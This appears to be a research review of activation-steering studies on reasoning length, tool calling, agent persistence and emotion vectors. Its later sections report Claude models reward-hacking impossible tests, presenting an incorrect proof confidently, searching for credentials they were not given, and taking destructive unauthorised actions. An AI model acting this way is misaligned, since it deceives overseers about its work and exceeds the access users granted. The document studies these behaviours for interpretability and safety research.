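A steering vector computed from complete responses can include the signal to stop, along with everything else that differs between long and short reasoning. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by finding a vector for how concise each reasoning step is, which required concise and elaborate reasoning about the same problem from the same model.

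When DeepSeek's 7B Qwen model worked through MATH-500, its 100 shortest responses usually began with a word such as "To" or "First", and its 100 longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the model to begin with "To" reduced its token use by a factor of 5.4 across four benchmarks, while it kept 60% of its original accuracy. The researchers call this direct style "fast thinking" and the model's usual style, with its planning and repeated checking, "slow thinking".

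They collected a fast and a slow response to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems and kept the pairs in which both were correct. They took only the first two reasoning steps from each fast response, then cut the paired slow response at the end of the step that brought it closest to the length of that excerpt. They recorded the activations at the last token of each excerpt.

Matching the lengths solves two problems. First, a model's activations carry information about a token's position in the text, so comparing token 80 with token 2,000 would partly measure position. Second, the two excerpts could otherwise come from different stages of the work. A whole fast response ends with a conclusion, while a slow excerpt of the same length may still be exploring the problem, so the difference between them would mix conciseness with being finished. Because the researchers add the vector at every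 token, a vector that included "finished" could make the model stop too early.

They compared the vector from the matched excerpts with two alternatives on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One alternative used only the opening words, so it might have captured little more than the difference between "To" and "Okay". The other was taken from the end of the complete reasoning. Without steering, the 7B model used 6,189 tokens per question. Steering strongly towards fast thinking reduced this to 3,712 tokens with the matched excerpts, 4,872 with the opening words and 5,326 with the complete reasoning, so the matched excerpts gave the most control over length. Their accuracy was slightly lower than that of the other two vectors at this strength, but the model was also reasoning much less.

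In this experiment a positive α means faster thinking, the opposite of the convention in ThinkEdit. Lin and colleagues also steered later layers, roughly the last third of the network in the 7B model. Its results on two of the benchmarks, averaged over eight responses per question, were as follows:

| α | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
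| −6 (slowest) | 94.0% | 4,538 | 52.9% | 15,843 |
| −4 | 94.1% | 4,194 | 55.4% | 15,145 |
| −2 | 93.5% | 3,885 | 53.7% | 14,365 |
| 0 (no steering) | 92.9% | 3,404 | 52.5% | 12,451 |
| 4 | 91.4% | 2,785 | 50.4% | 10,943 |
| 8 | 89.4% | 2,233 | 53.3% | 8,736 |
| 12 | 85.5% | 1,803 | 42.1% | 7,825 |
| 16 (fastest) | 81.1% | 1,411 | 41.7% | 6,233 |

Token use changes steadily with α, but accuracy does not. At α = −4, the model wrote about 22% more tokens on the AIME and gained 2.9 points. At α = −6, it wrote still more tokens but lost most of that gain. At α = 16, it wrote half as many tokens on the AIME and scored more than ten points lower.

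The same value of α also affected different models very differently. At α = 16, AIME accuracy fell from 69.2% to 21.7% in DeepSeek's 32B Qwen model, but only from 76.7% to 71.2% in QwQ-32B, another reasoning model of the same size.

### Steering particular kinds of reasoning

Longer reasoning may contain more checking, more changes of plan or just more words. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to steer some of these components separately. They compared five DeepSeek-trained reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 varied tasks. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences, and a larger share of those sentences abandoned one approach for another (backtracking), stated how sure the model was (uncertainty) or tested an idea with an example (example testing).

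To make vectors for these behaviours, the researchers generated 500 chains of reasoning and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mark where each behaviour occurred. For backtracking, they averaged the activations over the marked passages and the token just before each one, then subtracted the average over the whole dataset. The preceding token matters because the change of course may begin there, before it shows in the text. They made the vectors for the other behaviours the same way.

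To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector at each candidate layer would change the model's next-token predictions, and took the layer with the largest effect. They left out early layers, where the vectors mostly reflected particular words. The best layers were near the middle of the network, such as layer 12 in the 8B Llama model.

The researchers then steered three models on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector increased the share of tokens that showed the matching behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share. Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions, so it seems possible to make a model change its approach more often without increasing the doubt it expresses by the same amount.

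This is closer to what someone would want from a more diligent agent than extra length alone. An agent stuck on a bug might benefit from backtracking, and one about to submit its work might benefit from testing an example. But Venhoff and colleagues measured how often each behaviour appeared, not whether it helped, and a model can backtrack from a correct approach. They also limited responses to 1,000 tokens, so the experiment can't show what the vectors do over long reasoning.

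### When extra reasoning helps

The improvements from steering come from more than extra tokens. Lin and colleagues compared their vector with a common way of prolonging reasoning, adding "Wait" to a finished solution so that the model reconsiders it. Doing this three times in a row made the 7B model write an average of 5,285 more tokens per question across four benchmarks and lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points. Steering at α = −4 added only 1,607 tokens and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. In the examples the researchers examined, slower thinking contained more checking and more changes of strategy, which may account for the difference.

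The comparison for shorter reasoning came out the same way. The researchers cut off the unsteered model's reasoning at the average length the steered model had used on that question and made it answer. Across models and benchmarks, the steered model scored 8 to 11 points higher than the model that was cut off. Apparently, reasoning concisely from the start works better than losing the end of the usual reasoning.

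Extra reasoning seems to help most when the model would otherwise have done too little. The ThinkEdit results were better on easy problems than on hard ones, and the models sometimes answered those easy problems after fewer than 100 tokens. On other easy questions, a model reasons more than it needs to. Sheng and colleagues used negative steering on the easiest level of MATH-500 and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and substantially reduced reasoning tokens without lowering accuracy. The effect of steering therefore depends on how much the model would have reasoned without it, as well as on the difficulty of the problem.

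The need for reasoning also varies within a single response, so Lin and colleagues built a system that changes the steering strength as the model writes. At each token, it compares the predictions that the model's earlier layers would make with its final layer's prediction. If they differ much more than they did over the last eight tokens, the system treats this as a sign of difficulty and switches to slow thinking (α = −4). Otherwise, it raises α step by step, to at most 4, to speed the model up.

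Slowing the model down at difficult points raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average across four models and four benchmarks, while using 8.6% fewer tokens. As a check, the researchers also switched at random between the slowest and fastest strengths. On the AIME, the 7B model used 14,505 tokens and solved 52.5% of the problems with random switching, compared with 10,851 tokens and 53.8% when it slowed down at difficult points. The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much on 30 problems, but the reduction in tokens is large. A vector that makes a model reason more everywhere will waste part of the extra reasoning.

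### When less reasoning is better: stopping loops

The most extreme example of unproductive reasoning came from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with under a billion parameters that often gets stuck repeating the same few lines when its "thinking" mode is on. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that 93.0% of its responses on MATH-500 hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Measured by reasoning tokens, the model made close to the maximum effort on nearly every problem, but it solved only 7.9% of the problems.

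Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra largely fixed this problem. They asked Astra to improve the small model's mathematics by changing its weights directly, without the usual training, and Astra edited 0.016% of them. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 48.1%, and the share of responses that reached the token limit fell to 33.1%. The edit also helped outside mathematics, raising the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0% to 62.3%.

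Astra changed weights, but it began as if it were making a steering vector. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructed the steps from Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a passage of productive reasoning and a version of it that goes round in circles. It then took the difference between the mean activations for the productive and circular texts and scaled it to length 1 to get a "loop direction", u.

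Astra then edited the MLP parts of layers 15 and 19. An MLP adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream, and these vectors are the columns w_j of its output matrix. Astra changed selected columns as follows:

w_j ← w_j − α(u·w_j)u

With α = 1, this is the same kind of projection as in ThinkEdit, and the column no longer pushes the model towards looping. Astra's final edit used α = 6 and changed only the 64 columns in each layer that had contributed most to loops. An edited column that had added a along u now adds −5a, so it pushes the model away from looping whenever it is active.

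To find the best edit, Astra tried several versions on training problems. The original model solved about 9% of them. Removing the loop direction from every column in the two layers raised this to 33%, and the final edit raised it to 55%. A control using a random direction reached only 12.5%, so an arbitrary disturbance of those layers probably would not have broken the loops.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argue that the edit is a form of activation steering. At each token, the edited layers add some amount of the vector u to the residual stream. That amount depends on the current activations, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount every time. They also point out that the instructions to Astra mentioned looping as a possible problem, but not how to fix it.

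Even a constant vector can have a similar effect. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained a very small set of the model's weights on its own correct answers. The training mostly changed weights that act almost like a constant. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model gave the same accuracy as editing only those weights. Astra's edit alone scored 52.1% on MATH-500, and adding a half-strength version of Syed's full edit raised this to 62.2% in the same tests. The combination also used half as many tokens, so the model reasoned less.

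These edits helped mostly by keeping the model from getting caught in loops. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% with its thinking mode switched off, so it could already solve many of the problems when it did not loop. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

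With the anti-looping edits, the model used fewer reasoning tokens but finished its work far more often. Judged by token counts alone, the edits would have seemed to reduce the model's effort. Studies of steering and reasoning length therefore need to report how many responses finish and how many repeat themselves, as well as the average length.

### Do effort settings use the same directions?

Developers' effort settings also change how much a model reasons. The four steering experiments from 2025 don't show whether these settings work by moving the model's activations along similar directions, because they did not compare their vectors with low, medium and high effort settings. Researchers with access to the activations of a model that offers such settings could run the same problems at each setting and measure the activations along a reasoning-length vector. If the values rose with the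 setting, they could then remove that direction at the high setting and see whether the model reasoned as briefly as it does at the low one.

Finding a vector that lengthens reasoning would not show that its direction represents effort. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the steering strength. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. A vector that lengthens reasoning at one strength may therefore have a different effect at another strength or when combined with other vectors. Several different vectors can also lengthen reasoning, including the tool-calling vector of Esakkiraja and colleagues.

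## Can steering make an agent act, keep going or stop?

Steering can change whether a model calls a tool at a given moment, and it can make an agent more likely to stop when its instructions are impossible. There is much less evidence that it can make an agent keep going. Most experiments change one decision at a time, but persistence depends on a series of decisions, each made after the result of the previous one.

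### Direct tests of persistence

Yap ran the most direct test, and the persistence vector failed. Yap built steering vectors for five traits, including persistence and autonomy, in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on sparse-autoencoder features and used the autoencoder to convert the probe into a vector. The agent worked through 50 scenarios, once without steering and once under each of 35 steered conditions, for 1,800 runs.

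Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were requests for help from the user. At a strength of 3, the autonomy vector reduced these requests by 0.87 standard deviations and increased the tool calls the agent made on its own initiative by 1.04 standard deviations. The persistence vector had the weakest effect of the five vectors. Its probe also explained the least variance in its trait, 56% compared with 87% for autonomy. So the vector may have failed because it captured persistence poorly, not because the model has no direction for persistence.

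The scenarios may also have given persistence little chance to show. In 38% of them, the unsteered agent made no tool calls at all, so it never met a failed action that it could retry. (The next section covers a feature linked to persisting after failure.)

Researchers have found a direction for giving up in a much simpler system. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) studies a transformer that writes out a route one move at a time and then outputs "end", sometimes before it has reached the goal. The researchers found the direction by comparing activations from these early stops with activations from late in successful routes. Adding it during successful routes made the model predict "end", but adding a random direction of the same size did not. The direction was almost unrelated to the one for having reached the goal, with a cosine similarity of 0.094, so the model does not seem to have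 mistaken its position for the goal.

Removing the stopping signal helped less. When the model was about to stop, its activations also held an unusually noisy record of its position. In 32 such cases, removing the signal made the model less likely to stop but hardly changed its probability of making an illegal move. Reducing the excess activity elsewhere in the activations lowered that probability more. Apparently, removing the stopping signal kept the model going without correcting the noisy record of its position.

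### The decision to call a tool

An agent loop usually continues only if the model makes another tool call, so persistence depends partly on the decision to make one. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision mainly in Qwen3-8B. When this model calls a tool, its first output token is a special marker, so the decision can be read from the model's prediction of that one token.

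The researchers wrote pairs of coding prompts that differed in only one verb. A request to "write" a function typically led to a tool call, while a request to "discuss" it led to an ordinary reply. They kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb changed whether the model called a tool, and used 300 for analysis and 200 for testing. To locate this decision in the model, they copied activations from the "write" version into a run on the "discuss" version, one layer and token position at a time. Copying them at the last prompt token in layer 24 restored the tool call on every test prompt. The tool-call vector is the average difference between the two versions' activations at that point, over the 300 analysis pairs.

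Adding the vector to "discuss" prompts raised the marker's average score from 25.11 to 32.50. On "write" prompts, the score without steering was 32.28. The vector therefore covered this share of the gap between the two kinds of prompt:

(32.50 − 25.11) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 1.03

Adding the vector had a slightly larger effect than changing the verb. Subtracting it from "write" prompts had an equally large effect in the opposite direction.

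These prompts were easy cases because the researchers had kept only pairs in which one word determined whether the model called a tool. They therefore tested the same vector on telecoms tasks from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. These tasks had 16 to 43 tools and thousands of tokens of history. At 200 points where the model would have replied in text, adding the vector produced a tool call 70.0% of the time. At 200 others where it would nearly always have called a tool, subtracting the vector lowered the rate of tool calls from 99.5% to 63.0%. Random vectors of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions. Gong and colleagues did not check whether the extra calls used the right tool or helped to complete the task.

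The vector seems to reflect "discuss" suppressing a tool call that the surrounding instructions already made likely, rather than "write" creating a signal in favour of acting. With a neutral request, the average probability of a call was 85%, compared with 0.4% for "discuss" and similar verbs. Without the part of the instructions that explains how to format a tool call, the model almost never called a tool.

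The researchers traced the suppression with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but break an MLP's computation into features. Features more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active on "write" prompts, and the "discuss" features mostly made a tool call less likely. Switching off five of them, out of 655,360, raised the share of "discuss" prompts that led to a tool call from 0% to 25.5%.

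Adding the tool-call vector therefore mostly cancels a signal that no tool is needed. This helps when the signal is wrong, but the vector also cancels correct signals. The same imbalance appeared in all seven models tested, from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, although the vector transferred much less well to new kinds of task in the Granite model.

### When the model reasons before it acts

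Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. A model that reasons first has more opportunity to overcome the push, or to be talked into it. Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose probe predicted tool calls before any reasoning, measured how often steering reversed the decision in two reasoning models. At the highest strengths, on 100 test examples in each direction, the rates were as follows:

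| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned. On When2Call, steering induced 62% of calls with reasoning and 29% without it.

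The reasoning often changed to support the new decision. Two other models judged how Qwen3-4B's reasoning had changed on When2Call, and they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had induced a call. In 53 of these, the steered reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user wishes that supported the call. The decision to act would therefore look considered to someone reading the log.

Suppressing tool calls could make a model reason more while doing less. In one example, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The unsteered model quickly searched for one. The steered model's reasoning was 2.87 times as long, and much of it was about whether the city's name needed a state after it. The model then asked the user for more information.

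### Changing the number of tool calls in a run

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, came closer to measuring effort over a run, because they counted all the tool calls a model made before its final answer. They had five open models begin each step with a heading, such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". They then computed a vector from the activations at the start of these headings:

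v = (mean at "Reasoning" headings) − (mean at headings for one tool)

Adding v at the start of a heading pushes the model towards more reasoning and away from the tool. Removing v by projection has the opposite effect. The researchers made a separate vector for each tool and steered only where the model was about to write a heading. Some of their results, with the average number of tool calls per question followed by accuracy, were:

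| Model and task | No steering | v added | v removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1.93; 51.0% | 0.35; 48.3% | 2.25; 48.8% |
| Mistral Small, mathematics | 1.55; 76.0% | 0.13; 65.4% | 2.21; 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, current facts | 2.05; 56.0% | 1.50; 45.0% | 3.87; 44.0% |
| Mistral Nemo, current facts | 1.19; 59.0% | 1.20; 47.0% | 1.87; 45.0% |

Steering that removed v made all five models call tools more often but answer less accurately, on both mathematics and questions about current facts. The researchers infer that the unsteered models were not simply using tools too little.

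Adding v lowered accuracy on current facts, which they attribute to fewer searches, since a model cannot look up recent information without a tool. This doesn't explain the result for Mistral Nemo, which searched as often as before but scored 12 points lower. Some of the drop may come from v disrupting the model in ways unrelated to how much it searches.

### When a model fails to act

Increasing tool use makes more sense when a model fails to make tool calls it needs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, call this the "Lazy Agent" failure. A probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted almost perfectly whether a request needed a tool, but the model called a tool for only 11% of the requests that needed one.

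Their Activation Steering Adapter (ASA) uses the probe to decide which way to steer. It edits the activation h once, at the last prompt token, before the model starts to write:

h′ = h + g·α·v

The vector v combines a general direction for needing a tool with one for the type of request, such as code or translation. The value of g is +1 if the probe predicts with high confidence that the request needs a tool, −1 if it predicts with high confidence that it doesn't, and 0 otherwise, which leaves the activation unchanged.

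With ASA, the model made 35% of the necessary tool calls on the test set, up from 11% without steering. It called tools on 5% of the requests that needed none, down from 15%. F1, a score that combines missed and unnecessary calls, rose from 0.18 to 0.50. Steering with a random vector of the same size produced no more necessary calls than no steering. When the ASA vector was applied without the probe's control, the model still made 36% of the necessary calls, but it also called tools in half of the cases where it shouldn't have. The probe therefore helped mainly by preventing unnecessary calls.

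Even with ASA, the model missed almost two thirds of the necessary calls, and raising α from 3 to 4 did not help. The probe was almost perfect, so the difficulty seems to lie in turning the signal into a call. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better, making 72% of the necessary calls, up from 44%. Some of the "lazy" failures may also have been attempts to use a tool in the wrong format, because Wang and colleagues counted a call only if the output contained an exact marker.

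Many agents also have more than two choices, since they can call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline the task. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) therefore tracked which option the model chose after steering. In 87 test cases, Qwen3-8B was going to call a tool when it should have declined. Steering stopped the tool call in 52 of these, but in 14 of the 52 the model chose another wrong option.

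Steering can also improve the overall result while spoiling decisions that were already right. In Phi-3.5-mini, steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but it spoiled 52 of the 93 already correct decisions to which the system applied a vector. A random vector and the reversed vector each produced a net gain of 14, so some of the improvement came from merely disturbing the model. An experiment on persistence would also need to count the decisions that steering spoils and compare the results with those from random and reversed vectors.

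### Stopping when a task is impossible

Sometimes an agent needs to act less. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, gave impossible instructions to agents that operate phones and other graphical interfaces by reading screenshots. Some contradicted themselves, such as an instruction to click the delete button to save a file. Others did not match the screen, such as an instruction to click a red button when every button was blue. In both cases the agent should have ended the task and reported the problem.

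On average, the five open models that the researchers later steered handled 7% of the impossible instructions correctly. In 73% of cases, they still performed the type of action that the original, feasible instruction called for. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but acted anyway.

The researchers' system, ConflictGuard, first adds a prompt telling the agent to check whether the instruction is feasible. It then uses separate vectors to detect a conflict and to respond to it. To make the detection vectors, the researchers paired feasible instructions with impossible versions and recorded the activations just before the model chose an action. For each kind of conflict, they found the main direction along which the pairs differed. To make the response vector, they gave the model the same prompt with two endings, one that terminated the task and one that clicked on the screen,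 and compared the activations over those endings.

While the agent runs, ConflictGuard measures the cosine similarity between the current activations and each detection vector. It adds the response vector at several layers only if at least one of the two similarities passes its threshold.

With ConflictGuard, the five models handled 59% of the impossible instructions correctly, while success on feasible tasks fell only from 76% to 73%. The prompt accounted for part of the gain. Averaged over the two kinds of conflict, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11% with no intervention, 41% with the prompt alone and 70% with the full system. UI-Venus, a model trained specifically for graphical interfaces, scored 1%, 3% and 55% under the same three conditions, so nearly all its improvement came from steering.

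Like ASA, the system has to steer selectively. When the researchers applied the response vector to every input, success on feasible tasks fell from 71% to 46% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 77% to 29% in another model, UI-TARS. A vector for stopping evidently makes an agent abandon feasible tasks too, unless something else identifies the infeasible ones.

Most of these tests involved a single screen and a single action. Huang and colleagues also ran Qwen3-VL-8B on 50 longer tasks where the conflict appeared only after several steps, such as when the agent reached a page that lacked the item it needed. The agent handled 2% of these correctly without help, 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard. This was a small test of one model, but steering changed the outcome of multi-step runs, not just the next token. The researchers did not include temporary faults that clear on retry, so it is unclear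 whether ConflictGuard would make an agent give up on those too.

### Exploring before settling on an action

An agent can keep acting but stop looking for alternatives. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) was an early demonstration that steering can counteract this. The agent, based on the model Mixtral-8x7B, repeatedly chose between two buttons, which gave random rewards that varied around a fixed average for each button. It had to find the button with the higher average, but it usually settled on one after a few presses, sometimes the wrong one. It did so even when both buttons had the same average.

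The researchers measured how open the choice was by its entropy:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, which they estimated by generating 25 responses to the same prompt. If the agent always presses one button, H is 0. If it presses each half the time, H is about 0.69, the maximum for two options. They then computed a steering vector from activations z recorded just before each choice:

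u = (1/Z) Σ H·(z − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average activation over the same run, and Z is a scaling constant. Moments when the agent was undecided have a high H and contribute most to the vector. This method doesn't need separate groups of "exploring" and "not exploring" examples, so it suits a quantity that varies by degree.

Adding the vector u while the model wrote made its choices more varied and its written thoughts less certain. Raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to make a model's output more random, did not have these effects. It varied the wording, but the agent still committed to one button until the output was too garbled to contain a valid choice. Adding u also worked when the researchers described the same problem as a different scenario.

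Too much exploration can lower an agent's reward. If the buttons give average rewards of 95 and 105, an agent that keeps pressing both equally often averages 100 per press, 5 less than if it settled on the better one.

Work on early commitment in longer tasks has so far produced weaker results. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) includes a small steering test on five questions. The researchers steered towards activations from questions with consistent step counts and high accuracy, and compared how much the number of steps varied between runs of each question, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. The variation fell on two questions, from 0.31 to 0.18 and from 0.27 to 0.12. On the other three, it stayed the same or rose slightly, and steering sometimes disrupted the reasoning. The researchers suggest they may have steered too late, since they steered at step 4 and a prompt starts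 to affect the run at step 3.

### A signal that predicts but does not control

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer failure in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9×9 grid described in text. At each step it reasoned and then chose to move left, right, up or down.

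The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and forced a choice to see which move it currently preferred. Its preference typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. They also trained a readout on activations from up to 12 of the latest reasoning tokens to predict how strongly the model favoured a single move. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the measured values (1 would be a perfect ordering), compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning.

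The researchers then steered the same activations towards particular moves. The model switched to the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. Replacing the whole 12-token state with one from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Adding one sentence to the text claiming that the model's second choice was correct had a larger effect. The model switched to that move in 62.5% of cases even when it was at least 95% committed to another.

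This result doesn't show that the model's choices can't be steered. Okcu and colleagues point out that they had no direction known to work in this model, which they could have used to check that their method could change an action at all. They also tested only certain layers and types of edit. And the readout predicted how decided the model was, while the steering vector was meant to change which move it chose.

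Where the vectors came from may help explain the contrast with the tool-call vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared sources of activations across three models and found that the most effective vectors came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour. The tool-call and heading vectors both come from such points. But Okcu and colleagues also steered just before the model answered, so location alone can't explain their result.

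### From one decision to a whole run

A small change in an agent's probability of stopping at each turn could, in principle, have a large effect on persistence. If an agent has the same probability p of ending its run at every turn, the average run lasts 1/p turns. A steering vector that lowered p from 10% to 5% would double the average run from 10 turns to 20.

Real agents tend to stop just after submitting work, rather than at a constant rate. Zheng and colleagues also saw this pattern in FrontierSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, where 77.4% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit and nearly all of these had a submission in the last 5% of the run. Only 30% of submissions just before a stop set a new best score, compared with 44% of the other submissions in the same runs. A vector applied at every turn would therefore act mostly on turns where the agent was going to continue anyway.

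Better single decisions also don't necessarily lead to better runs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steered which tool a model called, not whether it called one. In eight models, they switched the call to a chosen tool in 56% to 78% of test pairs, and in 31% to 43% of calls taken from stored customer-service conversations. They also ran 20 live airline tasks in which they replaced the model's choice of tool with the one its activations seemed to indicate. The success rate changed by −30 to +5 percentage points, depending on the model, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

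The pattern of stopping suggests a better test of a persistence vector. Researchers could record activations just after an agent submits work, compare those from runs that then stopped with those from runs that continued on the same task, and steer only at those moments. To tell whether the extra turns were worthwhile, they would need to score the final work, repeat the experiment with random directions, and include tasks that were already complete or permanently blocked.

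## Do emotion and character directions change how an agent responds to failure?

Researchers can also steer a model with vectors for emotions, such as desperation, or for character traits, such as perfectionism. In Anthropic's experiments on two Claude models, steering with these vectors changed what the model did when it was stuck, even though the vectors don't represent particular actions. Depending on the vector, the model cheated more or less often, or stopped to think before forcing its way past an obstacle. Most of this work measured the kind of response a model gave to failure, and very little measured how long the model kept trying.

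### Desperation and cheating

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers found emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which characters feel each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and took the pattern characteristic of each emotion as its vector.

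Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026), in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, applied the same method to a small model built for security work, and give the arithmetic:

r_e = μ_e − (1/171) Σ μ_e′

Here μ_e is the mean activation over the stories about emotion e, and the sum runs over all 171 emotions. Subtracting the overall mean removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in neutral dialogues, since that variation occurs without emotional content.

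In Sonnet 4.5, the vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller and asked for advice, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to a life-threatening level, although only the number in the message changed. Late in one coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model detected how fast it was using its token budget.

The researchers then gave the model coding tasks that no honest solution could complete. One task was to write a function that could sum a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, and switched to a function that passed the tests but would not work on lists in general. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

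Activity along the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests. This pattern might have been a side effect of being stuck, so the researchers also steered the model on similar tasks. Adding the "desperate" vector made it cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

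Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, and the model's text became agitated, with outbursts in capital letters and open talk of cheating. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Someone reading the logs of those runs would see no sign that anything had pushed the model towards a shortcut.

Anthropic also found that emotion vectors mostly track the emotional content of the current passage, not the model's state over time. The rise after each failed attempt therefore probably reflects the failures accumulating in the text the model reads rather than a mood that lasts between attempts. The cheating rates also don't measure persistence, since a model could cheat more often after either more attempts or fewer.

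Even without steering, agents often respond to failure by faking success. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the agent made an unrecoverable error, and 84% of fabricated success began at or after that error. A vector that changes how often a stuck model cheats would therefore affect a common way agents fail.

### Long runs of failure in Claude Mythos Preview

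Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, contains similar observations from much longer runs. When the model repeatedly failed at a task, the "desperate" and "frustrated" vectors became more active, often while it was repeating the same reasoning. In some cases the increase came shortly before the model cheated.

In one run, the model had to prove an inequality that was unprovable as stated. The "desperate" vector rose during the early attempts and stayed high while the model said it was giving up but kept trying. It dropped when the model settled for proving a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. The model reworked this approach 56 times and finally presented an incorrect proof with confidence, while the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors were rising.

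In another run, the model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool was broken and returned no output. The model tried 847 times, with increasingly unusual workarounds. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed, while "desperate" built up gradually. The "sorry" vector rose towards the end, as the model repeatedly drafted an apology for being unable to answer. The model was extremely persistent as measured by the number of actions, but reporting the broken tool after a dozen tries would have served the user better.

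The model did occasionally give up and return an empty answer during a rare fault that Anthropic calls answer thrashing, though it usually recovered. In this fault, the model writes a different word from the one intended, then repeats the mistake after identifying it. Averaged over 40 examples, activation of the vectors for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" spiked at the first error and stayed high until the model recovered.

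These observations are all correlational, because the researchers monitored the vectors during the runs but did not steer them to test whether the model would have stopped earlier or later.

### Forcing a way past an obstacle

Anthropic also examined sessions in which early versions of Mythos Preview pursued a user's goal too aggressively. In one, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the signing credentials. When it reported this, the user objected that it had managed to sign before. The model then searched for credentials it had not been given, using increasingly intrusive methods.

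During this search, a feature that Anthropic labels "persist-after-failure" became active after each error of a certain kind. Features for falling back on another method and for changing approach were also active then, and a feature that responds to words like "jackpot" grew stronger as the model made progress. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active too. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to meet the user's goal outweighed its assessment of risk.

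Of everything researchers have found inside these models, the persist-after-failure feature is the closest in name to persistence. But the only evidence that it matters here is that it was active in a single session, and the steering results Anthropic reports for that session are for the unsafe-code feature. This case therefore doesn't show whether adding the persist-after-failure feature would make an agent try again, or whether the feature only marks places in the text where a retry follows an error.

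The steering experiments tested how often the model took destructive actions, such as deleting files the user never asked to delete. An action counted as destructive if it was hard or impossible to reverse and the user had not authorised it or had forbidden it. The researchers took real coding sessions that contained such an action and cut each one off just before it. They then had the model continue from that point many times, with and without steering, and counted how often it took a destructive action and how often it first wrote out some reasoning.

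They tested a large set of vectors, including some for character traits, which they built from contrasting personality prompts. Three groups of vectors had reliable effects:

| Vectors added | Examples | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | peaceful, relaxed | less | more |
| Negative emotions | frustration, paranoia | more | fewer |
| Rigorous character | perfectionist, cautious, analytical | more | fewer |

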